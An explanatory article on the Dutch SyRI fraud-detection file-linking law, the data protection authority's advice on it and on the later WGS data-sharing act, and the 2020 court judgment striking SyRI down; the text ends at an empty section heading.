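# The Dutch data protection authority's advice on SyRI and on the data-sharing act called "super-SyRI"

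## How SyRI worked and what the data protection authority advised

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) is the data protection authority of the Netherlands. It supervises how companies and public bodies use personal data, and it advises the government on bills that affect such data. Until 2016 it was called the College bescherming persoonsgegevens (CBP). Under the Dutch privacy act of that time, a ministry had to ask the CBP's advice on any bill or order in council (a rule made by the government, not by an act of parliament) that dealt largely with personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, keeps the duty to consult. The advice is not binding, so a minister who disagrees with it can still send the bill to parliament.

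Two principles recur in this advice. Under purpose limitation, a body that collected data for one purpose may not freely use them for an incompatible one. Under data minimisation, it may process no more personal data than its purpose requires.

Both rules are in tension with the idea of pooling government files to look for wrongdoers, and the authority has criticised two Dutch laws based on that idea. The first set up SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a legal instrument for linking government files and flagging people or firms for fraud investigation. This legislation consisted of Sections 64 and 65 of the SUWI Act, on the organisation of work and income agencies, and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree. It came into force in 2014, and the Hague District Court struck it down in February 2020. The second law is the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), which critics call "super-SyRI"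 and which took effect on 1 March 2025.

### From water bills to a statute

SyRI existed in practice well before there was a law for it. The government described this history in the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2013), the explanatory memorandum sent to the lower house of parliament with the bill. In 2003 the tax authority, the municipalities, the labour inspectorate, the public prosecutor and the two national benefit agencies (the UWV and the SVB) agreed to fight fraud together in "intervention teams", which the police later joined. The teams exchanged information on individual cases, which hardly anyone disputed, but they also linked whole files.

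Waterproof, which started in the province of Overijssel in 2004, is the best-known example. Investigators compared the addresses of people on benefit with the water use at those addresses. Use below five cubic metres a year suggested that nobody lived there and that the claimant might be living elsewhere with an undeclared partner. Use above 70 suggested extra residents, since one adult uses about 45. The CBP criticised the project. Its September 2006 framework for file linking in fraud cases allowed public bodies to link files systematically only if they selected people by risk indicators. The response to the criticism was the "black box", a closed environment in which a separate organisation linked coded files and released names only for the hits. SyRI was essentially the same method with a statutory basis.

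The teams did not use SyRI very often. They ran 160 projects between 2008 and 2014, 22 of which used SyRI or a precursor. From 2015, public bodies launched five SyRI projects under the new legislation.

### How a SyRI project ran

The Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014), the decree containing the act's detailed rules, sets out the procedure. At least two public bodies formed a partnership and applied to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment. They had to specify a concrete aim, the data each of them would supply, the indicators and the risk model. Each participant also had to explain why the intrusion on people's interests was proportionate and why no milder method would do.

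The minister then decided whether the application met the conditions. In practice he would take advice from the national steering group of the intervention teams. The tax authority, the UWV, the SVB and the inspectorate were all members of this group, so the organisations that filed applications also took part in checking them.

After approval the participants sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that the ministry had set up in 2001. It replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes and kept the key in a separate file. It linked the coded files and ran them against the risk model, a set of indicators fixed in advance. Where the result pointed to a raised risk, it decrypted the data and passed them to the minister. (In the papers on the bill the government called the coding "anonymous". As long as somebody holds the key, pseudonymous is the right word,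 and the explanatory note to the decree has it.)

Next, an analysis unit of the ministry's inspectorate reviewed the hits by name. It set aside those with an innocent explanation and issued risk reports on the rest, each a notice that a person or firm was worth investigating for possible fraud. The reports went to the participants who needed them for their work, and to the police or the public prosecutor if they asked. A report had no legal effect of its own, and recipients could choose whether to investigate. But they had to tell the unit within twenty months what had come of the reports, so that it could adjust the model. The inspectorate could also apply for a project as a supervisor, and its analysis unit was responsible for both the risk model and the risk reports.

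The government gave a few examples of indicators. People on benefit might be registered at different addresses but live at the same one. Someone's savings might rise sharply within a year, or a claimant might pay property tax on business premises. The decree does not include the models themselves.

The decree does contain a closed list of 17 categories of data that could go into SyRI:

- work
- administrative measures and sanctions
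- tax
- movable and immovable property
- grounds for exclusion from assistance or benefits
- trade
- housing
- identifying data, such as name, address, date of birth and sex
- civic integration
- compliance with laws and regulations
- education
- pensions
- reintegration duties
- debts
- benefits, allowances and subsidies
- permits and exemptions
- health insurance, but only whether a person had it

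The Inlichtingenbureau had to destroy its files within four weeks of handing over the hits. The minister had to destroy the data of anyone not included in a risk report within four weeks of the analysis. Risk reports stayed in a register for two years, and all other project data had to be destroyed within two years of the project's start.

### The government's case

The government called benefit fraud theft of public money and an attack on the solidarity that social security depends on. Agencies had detected €153 million of it in 2011, but nobody knew the full amount. Claimants have a legal duty to report their circumstances, but someone who wants money he is not entitled to will not report them or consent to a data exchange that would expose him. Visiting every claimant at home is impossible. The government therefore argued that the state should compare the data it already holds and send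 inspectors only where the comparison gives a reason. On this view, linking files also means fewer questions and visits for honest people. The government judged that the country's economic well-being and the prevention of crime outweighed the citizen's interest in his data.

There was little evidence that SyRI itself produced results. In one passage of the Tweede Kamer memorandum, the government reports an estimated yield of more than €23 million in 2010 for the completed intervention projects. In a later passage, it cites the same figure as evidence that SyRI has a "substantial" share in fighting fraud. Most intervention projects did not use SyRI, so the figure does not support that claim.

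An inspectorate report had warned the ministry about this in June 2012. It concluded that file linking had uncovered some fraud, but that municipalities gave too little feedback for anyone to judge its real effectiveness. A parliamentary committee of inquiry into fraud policy put this report to the ministry's former project leader, Ms Sabir, on 8 September 2023. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), she answered under oath that the ministry did no further research into effectiveness and relied on the figures it had. The ministry did put a duty to give feedback into the bill. This would help to measure SyRI's effectiveness later, but parliament could not use it in 2013 to judge whether the intrusion was worth it.

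She said the need for a change in the law was settled from the start, for two reasons. Municipalities had few staff to check many claimants and were asking for more ways to link files. And after years of consultation with the CBP, the understanding was that the minister could continue with SyRI but would at some point have to give it a basis in law. So the ministry was codifying a practice it already believed in. In her account, it was unthinkable at the time that a fraud would surface that the minister or a municipality had known nothing about.

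### The CBP's advice on the bill

On 16 March 2012, the ministry asked the CBP for advice on the bill. The CBP objected to the bill and advised the government not to submit it in that form. In the memorandum, the government summarised the objections and replied to each. The summary is in the government's words, and the CBP may well have put its objections more sharply.

The CBP's most basic objection was that the law left open which kinds of data the state could process, about whom and in what circumstances. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires legislation to specify this. The CBP wanted an order in council to do so, and added that the tasks of any new participant had to fit the purpose of the processing.

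The Council of State, whose Advisory Division gives legal opinions on bills, went further in December 2012. Its opinion and the government's reply of March 2013 are both in the Tweede Kamer's *Advies Raad van State en nader rapport* (2013). At that stage, the bill allowed file linking against "abuse" in social security, labour law, illegal employment, taxes and allowances, and against "related wrongs". The Council found this purpose broad, because it covered entire fields of policy, and vague, because it was unclear whether "abuse" required intent or whether a trivial breach counted as a "wrong". Citizens therefore could not foresee what the state might do with their data. Participants would test each project for proportionality, but in the Council's view this did not relieve the legislature of its own duty to define powers as concretely as it can.

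On this point the government did make concessions. It deleted "related wrongs" and illegal employment, and replaced "abuse" with "unlawful use of public money and public services". The Council had suggested an exhaustive list of the legal duties whose breach would count. The government put a list of statutes in the explanatory notes. It also argued that the purpose had to be broad enough for all the bodies that work together in practice. It added that each partnership would make the purpose specific, an argument the Council had just rejected.

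On data minimisation, the CBP asked the government to amend the bill in line with "select before you collect", using objective selection criteria fixed beforehand. The government again amended the memorandum instead, to say that participants would decide before each project which data and indicators they needed and would declare to the minister that they supplied nothing more. A later decree would describe the process.

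The CBP had more success on retention. It had asked the government to justify how long SyRI needed to keep data, and the government set a limit of two years, reasoning that the data behind a risk report are out of date by then. The government also promised to destroy data that did not lead to a report. But it set no limit for the agencies that receive the reports, because each has its own retention rules (the tax authority keeps its records for seven years) and a uniform limit had proved unworkable.

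The CBP also advised the government to properly address the legal duty to inform people in the memorandum. The government responded that it would provide general information through leaflets, websites, and a notice telling benefit applicants that their data might one day be used in a file comparison. It would not tell individuals that SyRI had processed their data or that they were the subject of a risk report. It argued that doing so would take disproportionate effort and reveal the method, allowing "calculating citizens" to adapt to it.

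The Council raised one objection that does not appear in the government's summary of the CBP's advice. The minister could issue a risk report whenever the analysis showed an "increased risk". The Council pointed out that a person may have two characteristics that statistically raise the chance of fraud while the chance remains small, and that reporting that person could then be a disproportionate intrusion. It asked for a sharper criterion or concrete examples, and the government chose to give examples.

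The Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2013), the government's written answers to the lower house a few months later, contains figures that support this worry. In 2012 a pilot called Waterproof 3 had examined water use in about 15,000 cases in the province of Gelderland. After analysis, the inspectorate passed 91 signals to municipalities. Of these, 81 turned out to be frauds that the municipality already knew about or cases with an ordinary explanation, such as a stay in an institution. Five were new frauds and five were still under investigation. At most, about one signal in nine led to a fraud that nobody had known of, even after the inspectorate had filtered them. The government commented that every detected case counts, and it used the results to improve SyRI's indicators.

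Three parties in the lower house asked whether the amended bill had gone back to the CBP, which it had not. The minister answered that resubmission was not customary, that the CBP had explained its advice orally and discussed how the ministry would deal with it, and that the CBP would get to see the decree. Members had the original advice, which the government had sent along with the bill, but not the CBP's opinion of the text they were voting on.

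### The decree of 2014

On 18 February 2014 the CBP again advised the government not to go ahead with the text as it stood, this time in its advice on the draft decree. The government replied in the Staatsblad note to the decree that it had studied the CBP's remarks closely and incorporated them. It did incorporate some of them. It corrected its explanation of when a milder method would be enough, set time limits for the use of feedback data, and stopped describing SyRI as the performance of a "legal obligation", a label the CBP had disputed both times.

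Little had changed on the main point. The CBP wanted the government to make clear in advance, as far as possible, which personal data would be selected. The government endorsed this "entirely", but said it could not write the selection into the rules because it differs from project to project. It offered the list of 17 categories and a worked example, in which the inspectorate, the tax authority and the UWV target rogue employment agencies in the cleaning trade and each supplies one narrow set of data about firms. This is about the easiest case possible. Sabir told the committee of inquiry that a project could also target a neighbourhood. Deciding whose data to leave out is much harder in that case.

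The CBP also asked for a fuller account of proportionality, given the kinds of data and the context. The government answered that it had already weighed proportionality in the act. But in the papers on the act, it had told the CBP that participants would test proportionality for each project and that the decree would specify how. The act and the decree thus refer to each other, and the agencies that wanted to use the data were left to weigh particular data against a particular aim.

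The Council of State (Raad van State, 2014) saw the same gap. In its opinion of 15 May 2014, it observed that one could hardly think of any personal data outside the 17 categories, and that the list seemed designed to give the agencies as much room as possible. The minister replied that the categories followed those agencies already used to check benefit claims, and that it was undesirable to exclude data in advance. He did, however, move the narrower descriptions from the notes into the decree, so that "health insurance data", for instance, could no longer include a person's medical claims. He declined to set a maximum age for data, but participants who wanted old data would have to explain why.

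Both advisers also raised concerns about sensitive data. In the 2013 memorandum, the government had assured parliament that the act gave no basis for using special categories of data in SyRI. At the time, these categories included health data and criminal records. The CBP doubted this assurance. The Council then found detention data and administrative fines in the draft list, along with descriptions of "compliance" and "debt" data that included established offences. By the time the minister conceded that the assurance had been "not entirely correct", the act was ten months old. He renamed the detention category "grounds for exclusion", kept the fines, and accepted that compliance and debt data could include criminal data if the agencies had obtained them lawfully. In 2023, Sabir still told the committee that the ministry had made clear that SyRI did not involve criminal or health data.

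The Council also returned to the people in the risk reports, who would probably never learn of an investigation that came to nothing and so would have no reason to ask whether they were in the register. It suggested telling them within a set time after the investigation ended. The minister refused for the reasons given in 2013, which were the effort involved and the risk of revealing the method, although the second reason is surely weaker once an investigation is over. Under the final decree, people got no separate notice of their entry in the register. They could find out only by asking, and the minister could refuse to answer while an investigation was running.

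Finally, the CBP wanted the evaluation of SyRI to cover the effects on privacy, and the ministry's internal data protection officer to report on those effects in writing every year. The government promised to take the advice on the evaluation into account. It had planned the evaluation for 2020, the year the court struck SyRI down. It responded to the request for a yearly report by noting only that the officer could already use privacy audits and a public register of data processing.

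## Why the court struck SyRI down, and how the WGS compares with it

In March 2018 a coalition of civil society organisations sued the State to stop SyRI. The coalition's members were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the privacy groups Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and Privacy First, an association of psychotherapists' practices, the national council of benefit clients and two authors. The trade union federation FNV joined them.

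In its judgment of 5 February 2020, published in English as *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court first ruled that some of the claimants could not proceed. The client council had no legal personality. The authors who had sued had shown no concrete link between their own lives and a SyRI project. This was hard for anyone to show, because the State did not tell people that it had processed their data, though a resident of a targeted neighbourhood might have managed it. The court allowed the other organisations to proceed.

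### Two accounts of the same system

The coalition described SyRI as a dragnet. It said the State, in secret, collected data on large groups of citizens without a specific target, sorted people into risk profiles and used data mining and deep learning. The State, by contrast, said SyRI used a "simple decision tree" to compare facts that agencies already held and look for discrepancies, such as a person who receives social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as a married person.

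During the case, the State explained a little more about the risk model. Each indicator was worth points, and less likely indicators were worth more. Anyone whose total stayed below a preset cut-off did not become a hit.

The court could not check any of this. The State disclosed neither the model nor the indicators, and gave no other verifiable information about them, because it feared that citizens would adapt their behaviour. So the judges worked mostly from the text of the legislation. They rejected the claim that SyRI allowed random data collection, since the list of 17 data categories was closed. They also accepted, based on what ministers had told parliament, that officials were not using deep learning or data mining at the time. But because the court was reviewing the legislation, it also considered what the text permitted. The definition of a risk model did not rule out these techniques,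 and officials could change the model after each round of feedback.

### The reasoning under Article 8

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state interfere with private life only if the interference has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about how seriously.

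The Hague District Court held that a risk report had no legal effect but did have a significant effect on the person in it. Agencies could keep and use the report without that person's knowledge. The coalition also wanted the court to call the report an automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits in principle. It argued that an official who merely removes false positives does not intervene meaningfully. The court left this question undecided because it could settle the case without answering it. It also did not rule on the other GDPR articles the coalition had invoked, or on the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

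The court also did not decide the question of legal basis. The coalition had argued that the legislation was not clear enough for people to foresee what the State might do. The judges followed the European Court of Human Rights in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about stored fingerprints and DNA, and saw no need to decide this if the legislation failed on necessity.

The court sided with the State on SyRI's aim, accepting its case for fighting benefit fraud and agreeing that it should use new technology to do so. The coalition objected that the SyRI projects had produced nothing and that stricter checks on applications would solve the real problem. The court replied that European case law does not require a state to prove beforehand that a measure works, so it did not hold the thin evidence on SyRI's results against the State.

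The court then weighed this aim against the intrusion, and the State lost on two grounds, one of which was transparency. The legislation did not show which facts could justify concluding that somebody posed a raised risk. The parliamentary papers contained a few examples, but the State did not explain what evidence supported them, how the algorithm worked or how the inspectorate had validated the model. People who ended up in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and those whose data went through SyRI without a report could not find out whether the State had been right to use their data.

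The judges tied this to the risk of discrimination. The coalition, with support from the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, argued that investigators who look only in poor neighbourhoods will find more fraud there and confirm the neighbourhood's bad reputation. The State admitted at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which the court did not consider unlawful in itself. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but it found a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for instance about low income or an immigrant background. It also found that outsiders could not check whether the safeguards removed that risk. The inspectorate's human check was not enough, because the inspectorate did not disclose how it made the final selection either.

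The other ground was the lack of an independent check beforehand. Each participant judged whether its own files were necessary, but nobody had to judge the whole set. Much of the intrusion comes from combining the files, so the State's argument that the separate tests added up to a full review is weak. The court did not count the national steering group as an independent check, because its advice did not bind the minister and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The State also relied on a single privacy impact assessment from before the GDPR applied instead of assessing each project, although there had been only five.

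The ruling does not ban risk profiling. The State cited earlier judgments in which the Central Appeals Tribunal had allowed agencies to link files to select people for inspection. The court did not dispute those judgments, but the cases involved small sets of data, and the profiles were based on objective criteria.

The court declared Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree without binding effect. It left Section 64 in force, so agencies could still form partnerships against fraud and exchange data in them. It refused to order the State to publish the risk models of two projects, so the coalition still did not know what the indicators were, though it could go to an administrative court for the models. The court also refused to order the State to destroy all SyRI data, because it found that demand too general.

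The State did not appeal, so no higher court has tested the reasoning. State Secretary Van Ark informed the lower house of this decision on 23 April 2020, according to Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), a letter from the coalition to the cabinet. The coalition took the decision to mean that the government agreed with the judgment, but a government can decide not to appeal a judgment it disagrees with.

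### Where the court agreed with the CBP

The court shared several of the concerns that the CBP had raised in 2012 and 2014. The CBP had asked the government to limit the data in advance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not process, which is almost exactly what the Council of State had written in 2014. The CBP had also asked for a real account of proportionality, and the court objected that the participants assessed it themselves. Both were also concerned about how little the people affected would learn.

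The court and the CBP differed on other points. The CBP's most basic objection was that the law left too much unspecified. This is largely an argument about legal basis, on which the court did not rule. The Council of State had called the bill's purpose vague, but the government later narrowed the purpose clause, and the court found it specific enough. The State's case failed because the risk model was secret, but neither that secrecy nor a demand for independent review before each project appears in the government's summaries of the CBP's advice. According to those summaries, the CBP asked for objective selection criteria fixed beforehand, which could still be secret. The CBP was right that the safeguards were too weak, but the court's main reasons were partly different.

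### The WGS bill

The government submitted the WGS bill on 24 April 2020, one day after Van Ark's letter (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2021). The plan went back to a December 2014 cabinet letter on fraud, according to the Tweede Kamer memorandum on the bill. Partnerships of public bodies had run into legal obstacles to sharing data. An agency usually had to show that each partner needed the data, and each partner then had to keep what it received confidential, which hindered joint analysis. Few laws provided for sharing with private parties.

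The bill would remove these obstacles for four existing partnerships. This description follows the text as submitted, the Tweede Kamer's *Regels omtrent gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), which parliament later amended.

The **FEC** (Financieel Expertisecentrum) deals with threats to the integrity of the financial system, including money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members are the prosecution service, the police, the tax authority and its investigation service, the financial intelligence unit, the central bank and the financial markets regulator. A participant can send the others a signal, which is a notice that some conduct or situation may be a reason to process data together. The participants discuss these signals and can also analyse their data jointly if one of them asks.

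**iCOV** (Infobox Crimineel en Onverklaarbaar Vermogen) looks for criminal or unexplained wealth and helps collect government claims that are about to become uncollectable. Police, prosecutors, the tax authority, the fine collection agency, the competition authority and others can request a report on a person's income and assets, or on their financial and business relations. iCOV can also apply preset indicators to coded data, describe a trend in a region, and then produce reports on named people based on the results.

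**The RIECs** (Regionale Informatie- en Expertisecentra) fight organised crime. They bring together the police, prosecutors, tax authority, mayors, municipalities, provinces, immigration service, labour inspectorate, the benefit agency UWV and several other bodies. A participant reports a signal, and the others weigh its seriousness, the number of similar signals and what anyone has already done about it. If they go ahead, they start with data such as housing, vehicles, income, property and permits. Where necessary, they add tax, police and criminal data, and data on sexual behaviour or orientation. They may process the same kinds of data about people in the suspect's immediate circle.

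**The ZVHs** (Zorg- en Veiligheidshuizen) handle complicated cases that combine crime, nuisance or danger with a need for care. Child protection, prisons, police, prosecutors and municipalities take part, as do private organisations such as probation services and mental health institutions. Somebody reports a case, and the participants discuss what each will do. They may use health data, but a care provider bound by medical confidentiality needs the person's explicit consent to share it, unless a law requires or allows disclosure or good care demands it.

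Participants must supply the listed data if the partnership needs them, unless they see weighty reasons not to. FEC and iCOV produce "steering information", data that amount to a first suspicion of unlawful activity or plans for it. Participants in the RIECs and ZVHs can also agree on interventions. The partnerships themselves get no powers to intervene, so each participant has to act under its existing powers. Results can also go to outsiders if the law provides for it and a committee on lawfulness has checked the transfer.

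The government could also designate new partnerships by order in council to combat serious crime, large-scale or systematic misuse of public money, or large-scale or systematic tax evasion. Either house of parliament would then have four weeks to demand that this be done by an act of parliament instead.

### Is it a "super-SyRI"?

The name "super-SyRI" seems to come from the coalition that won the SyRI case. The coalition's letter to the cabinet of 25 May 2020 does not use the name, but Privacy First's press statement about the letter, *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet*, has "Super SyRI" in its title. Piratenpartij, the Dutch Pirate Party, also attributes the name to the coalition. Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, later called the WGS "the so-called super-SyRI" in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Reactie op nadere adviezen wetsvoorstel Wet gegevensverwerking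 door samenwerkingsverbanden*.

The coalition meant mainly that SyRI was limited to government files, whereas the WGS would let public and private parties link theirs. It spoke of "four public-private SyRIs" and warned that all personal data, wherever it was stored, would be open to use. Aleid Wolfsen, the chair of the AP, made a similar comparison when the AP advised the upper house in 2021. According to the trade magazine Computable, he thought the WGS went further than SyRI and made unlimited surveillance possible.

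The table sets the SyRI legislation, as the court described it, beside the WGS bill of April 2020.

| | SyRI legislation | WGS bill, April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Benefit, allowance and tax fraud; breaches of labour law | Financial integrity, unexplained wealth, organised crime, complex care and safety cases; more by order in council |
| Participants | Public bodies; police and prosecutors could only receive reports | Police and prosecutors in all four; private parties possible in all except iCOV |
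| Data | 17 categories | A list for each partnership, with police and criminal data in all four and health data in the ZVHs |
| Trigger | A project approved by the minister; no suspicion of an individual | A signal, a reported case or a participant's request; no approval from outside |
| Automated analysis | In every project | Central to iCOV, possible in FEC, in the RIECs if an order in council adds it; not a listed activity of the ZVHs |
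| Duty to explain the logic | None | To the public, unless a participant sees weighty reasons against it |
| Retention | Two years at most | Five years at most, with exceptions |
| Safeguards | Coded linking, human review, feedback on results | The same, plus a lawfulness committee, logging, audits sent to the AP and an annual report |

The label "super-SyRI" is fair as a description of the WGS's scope. Under SyRI, the police and prosecutors could request a report at the end of the process. Under the WGS, they take part in the process and see the data that other participants contribute. The data are more sensitive, are kept longer, and can concern people whose only connection to a case is that they know somebody in it. Private parties with a legitimate interest can also receive results, but not those based on tax authority data, unless the data come from its investigation service. A minister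 had to approve each SyRI project and announce it in the Government Gazette. The WGS drops this safeguard and lets participants decide among themselves when to start.

The label "super-SyRI" fits the WGS's methods much less well. iCOV's indicator reports are close to what SyRI did, since officials run indicators over coded data and then attach names to the results. A ZVH meeting about one violent and mentally ill man is a different activity. A RIEC case also starts with a signal, whereas a SyRI project could start with a neighbourhood, though the RIECs may scan whole areas too. The coalition was wrong to call all four partnerships public-private, because the bill kept private parties out of iCOV, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) confirmed in its advice on the amended text. The lists of data are long and in places vague, but they do not cover all stored data.

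The bill partly improves on SyRI on both grounds on which the State lost in court. Partnerships that use automated analysis must explain their indicators to the public, but a single participant can block this for "weighty reasons". The State kept SyRI's indicators secret because it feared that fraudsters would adapt, and that fear could easily count as such a reason. The lawfulness committee must assess new kinds of processing, which nobody outside the fraud-fighting agencies did for SyRI. But the participants set up the committee themselves, and the bill neither requires its members to be independent nor makes its advice binding in general.

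The WGS can also be compared with the data sharing that preceded it. The four partnerships had existed for at least five years and were already sharing data under a patchwork of other laws, without most of these safeguards. The Council of State (Raad van State, 2021) made this comparison in a letter to the upper house and called the bill an important improvement on existing practice.

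## The AP's objections to the WGS and the government's answers

The government's best argument for the WGS was that the partnerships already existed and were sharing data on a weak legal basis. Organised crime concerns several agencies at once. In a human trafficking case, the same person may be both victim and offender, so the police, a municipality and a care provider may all have to deal with her. In a letter of 17 December 2021 from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, justice minister Ferd Grapperhaus argued that one act would give the partnerships a clear legal basis for sharing data. He said it would also add safeguards that no Dutch statute had yet set out in such detail. The partnerships would get no power to collect new data and could only pool data that participants already held lawfully.

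The AP agreed that fighting serious crime can justify deep intrusions on privacy, and that partnerships that need to pool data for this purpose should have a basis in an act of parliament. But it objected that the WGS went further than strictly necessary.

### From the first draft to the third advice

In July 2018 the ministry asked the AP to advise on a much broader first text, a framework act that would let the government create partnerships by order in council, for aims as wide as maintaining public order or supervising compliance with the law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) found in its *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS)* (2018) that the draft had far-reaching consequences for everyone's private life and too few safeguards.

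The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Wetgevingsadvies wetsvoorstel gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2019), dated 4 January, starts from the rule that each public body collects its own data, under its own powers, for its own task. The police generally need a suspicion before they can demand information. An inspector does not, but has milder powers. If the two pool their files, the police can obtain data they could not have collected themselves. The AP remarked that what the ministry called obstacles were just as much safeguards. It gave the example of a partnership of the police, the tax authority, two municipal departments, a housing corporation, a big landlord and the foundation behind the Museumkaart, a museum pass. The draft allowed this far-fetched combination and would in principle have required the participants to supply their data.

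The ministry revised the draft, and on 19 April the AP advised again. In its *Aanvullend advies wetsvoorstel gegevensverwerking samenwerkingsverbanden* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2019), it objected that the act would have almost no limits in scope or time, and that partnerships could choose whether to come under it. It also objected that nobody could judge whether the system was necessary until the government had written all the orders. The AP recommended a bill covering specific, existing partnerships, if possible a temporary one. Otherwise, it wanted every order to lapse after five years unless the government evaluated and renewed it.

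That draft also required the AP's permission before a partnership could profile people. The AP supported this but asked who would pay for the work. The minister's 2021 list of safeguards does not include this requirement.

The Council of State's first opinion, in late 2019, was also critical, and the government rewrote the bill around the four partnerships. The lower house passed an amended version in December 2020. According to the tax news site Nextens, D66, GroenLinks, SP, PvdD, Denk and the independent member Van Kooten-Arissen voted against it.

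The Senate then asked for the AP's opinion. In its third advice, of 9 November 2021, the AP acknowledged that the bill had improved because it now regulated four partnerships in the act itself, put tighter limits on creating new ones, and had more safeguards, including the lawfulness committees. The AP still advised the Senate not to pass the bill as it stood, and warned of "Kafkaesque" situations for large numbers of people. It added that provisions that are too broad also harm the police and prosecutors, who may find later that they cannot lawfully apply them.

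Wolfsen was blunter in public. According to the trade magazine Security Management, he compared the bill with the childcare benefits scandal and the FSV, a tax authority blacklist. Both outlets reported the outdated criticism that the government could add participants without parliament. The lower house had already amended the bill to give parliament a say, and the AP welcomed the amendment in its advice.

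### The European test

The AP bases its legal argument on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. A law may limit these rights only if the limit respects their essence and is necessary for a recognised general interest. Under the EU Court of Justice's strict reading, the law itself must contain clear and precise rules on its scope and application. It must specify the circumstances and conditions in which authorities may process data, so that the intrusion stays within what is strictly necessary.

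The AP took much of its detail from the Court's 2017 opinion on a draft agreement between the EU and Canada. Canada would have received data on air passengers and kept them for five years to fight terrorism and serious cross-border crime. The Court accepted that this aim could justify even serious intrusions, but it rejected several provisions:

- Canada could also use the data, case by case, for the oversight or accountability of public administration, which the Court found too vague.
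- Categories such as "all available contact information" were not precise enough.
- Canada could keep data on travellers who had left the country and had shown no sign of risk.
- Use of stored data required objective criteria and, except in urgent cases, a prior check by a court or an independent administrative body.

An agreement cannot enter into force after such an opinion unless the parties amend it. The AP reasoned that the EU cannot demand less protection from its own member states than from Canada.

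The minister rejected the comparison, saying that the WGS concerned other kinds of data, did not involve collecting new data or sending data outside the EU, and was not purely about criminal law. He also wrongly described the Canadian case, which was about passenger records, as one about traffic and location data. His other distinctions may well count against the requirement he was resisting at that point, a prior check by an independent authority. They do not affect the general test, which follows from the Charter and applies to any law that limits these rights. The minister agreed that the rules had to be clear and precise. The disagreement was about how much of that precision belonged in the act and how much could wait for a decree.

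### When a partnership may start

The AP found the bill's definition of a signal vague because it does not make clear when there is "a reason" to process data together. The processing may produce a "first suspicion" of unlawful activity, so a signal apparently requires less than a first suspicion. For iCOV, the partnership on unexplained wealth, the bill required no signal, only a participant's request. The AP wanted the act to require a clear and objective signal, based on sufficient indications, for all four partnerships.

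The AP tied this to the presumption of innocence. The EU directive applies the presumption from the moment somebody becomes a suspect, but some legal scholars say the presumption also requires the state to have some minimum level of suspicion before it uses any power against a person, including surveillance. The AP adopted this wider reading. It also cited a 2017 judgment in which the EU Court required sufficient indications before an authority could put someone on a list of possible fraudsters, partly because a listing could harm the presumption of innocence.

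In 2019, the AP had suggested the system for unusual transactions as a model. In that system, banks report transactions that meet set indicators, a financial intelligence unit analyses the reports, and only those it declares suspicious go to the investigators. The government replied that this would be hard to copy, because under the WGS the analysis produces a risk report rather than starting from one. With this answer, the government conceded the AP's point that the analysis should not start without grounds.

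In December 2021 the minister said the presumption of innocence is a principle of criminal procedure and has nothing to do with when data sharing may begin. He added that partnerships cannot intervene against anyone, and that their work would not amount to mass surveillance because they collect no new data. He did promise that the decree would set criteria for requests to iCOV and for the reliability and quality of signals, and said a single tip from a neighbour would be "completely insufficient".

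The minister's argument about the presumption of innocence is stronger than the AP's, because the directive supports the narrow reading. The AP did not really need to rely on that presumption, since the European test already requires a law to make clear when the authorities may act. The minister's argument about surveillance is much weaker, because SyRI did not collect new data either, and much of the intrusion came from combining files.

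### Vague and secondary purposes

The FEC, which deals with the integrity of the financial system, could process data about risks of financial crime, terrorist financing and "other serious forms of crime". The AP objected that the last category could come to cover less serious crime. In 2014 the EU Court had struck down a directive on telecommunications data partly because it did not strictly limit access to precisely defined serious crime. The AP suggested a threshold, such as offences with a maximum sentence of six years or more, with exceptions where necessary. The minister agreed to define the offences more closely in the decree, perhaps by theme.

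iCOV's purpose of mapping "unexplained or criminal wealth" seemed to allow an inquiry into any unexplained asset of any citizen. The AP wanted indications of a substantial asset or a particular offence, and the minister promised a lower limit, again in the decree.

The AP and the government disagreed more sharply about iCOV's secondary purposes, which were to collect government claims that were about to become uncollectable and to supervise the proper working of markets. The AP advised deleting both because it found that the government had not shown that these problems were serious enough or that agencies could not solve them with their existing powers. On market supervision, the AP cited the clause on public oversight that the Court had rejected in the Canadian case, though it acknowledged that the two clauses differ.

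The minister kept both purposes but promised that iCOV could pursue them only in connection with its primary ones, such as uncovering criminal wealth or money laundering, so an ordinary unpaid debt would not be enough. This would meet most of the objection, but it also leaves little reason for the act to name the secondary purposes.

The AP accepted that some data categories have to be broad. The RIECs, which fight organised crime, need as complete a financial picture as possible, and the AP did not see how they could work with a few selected items. It was stricter about the ZVHs, which handle complex care and safety cases. Their data could extend to a person's family and direct contacts, and then to the contacts of those contacts. The minister said he had never intended this and would limit the data to the first circle.

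### Are the partnerships necessary?

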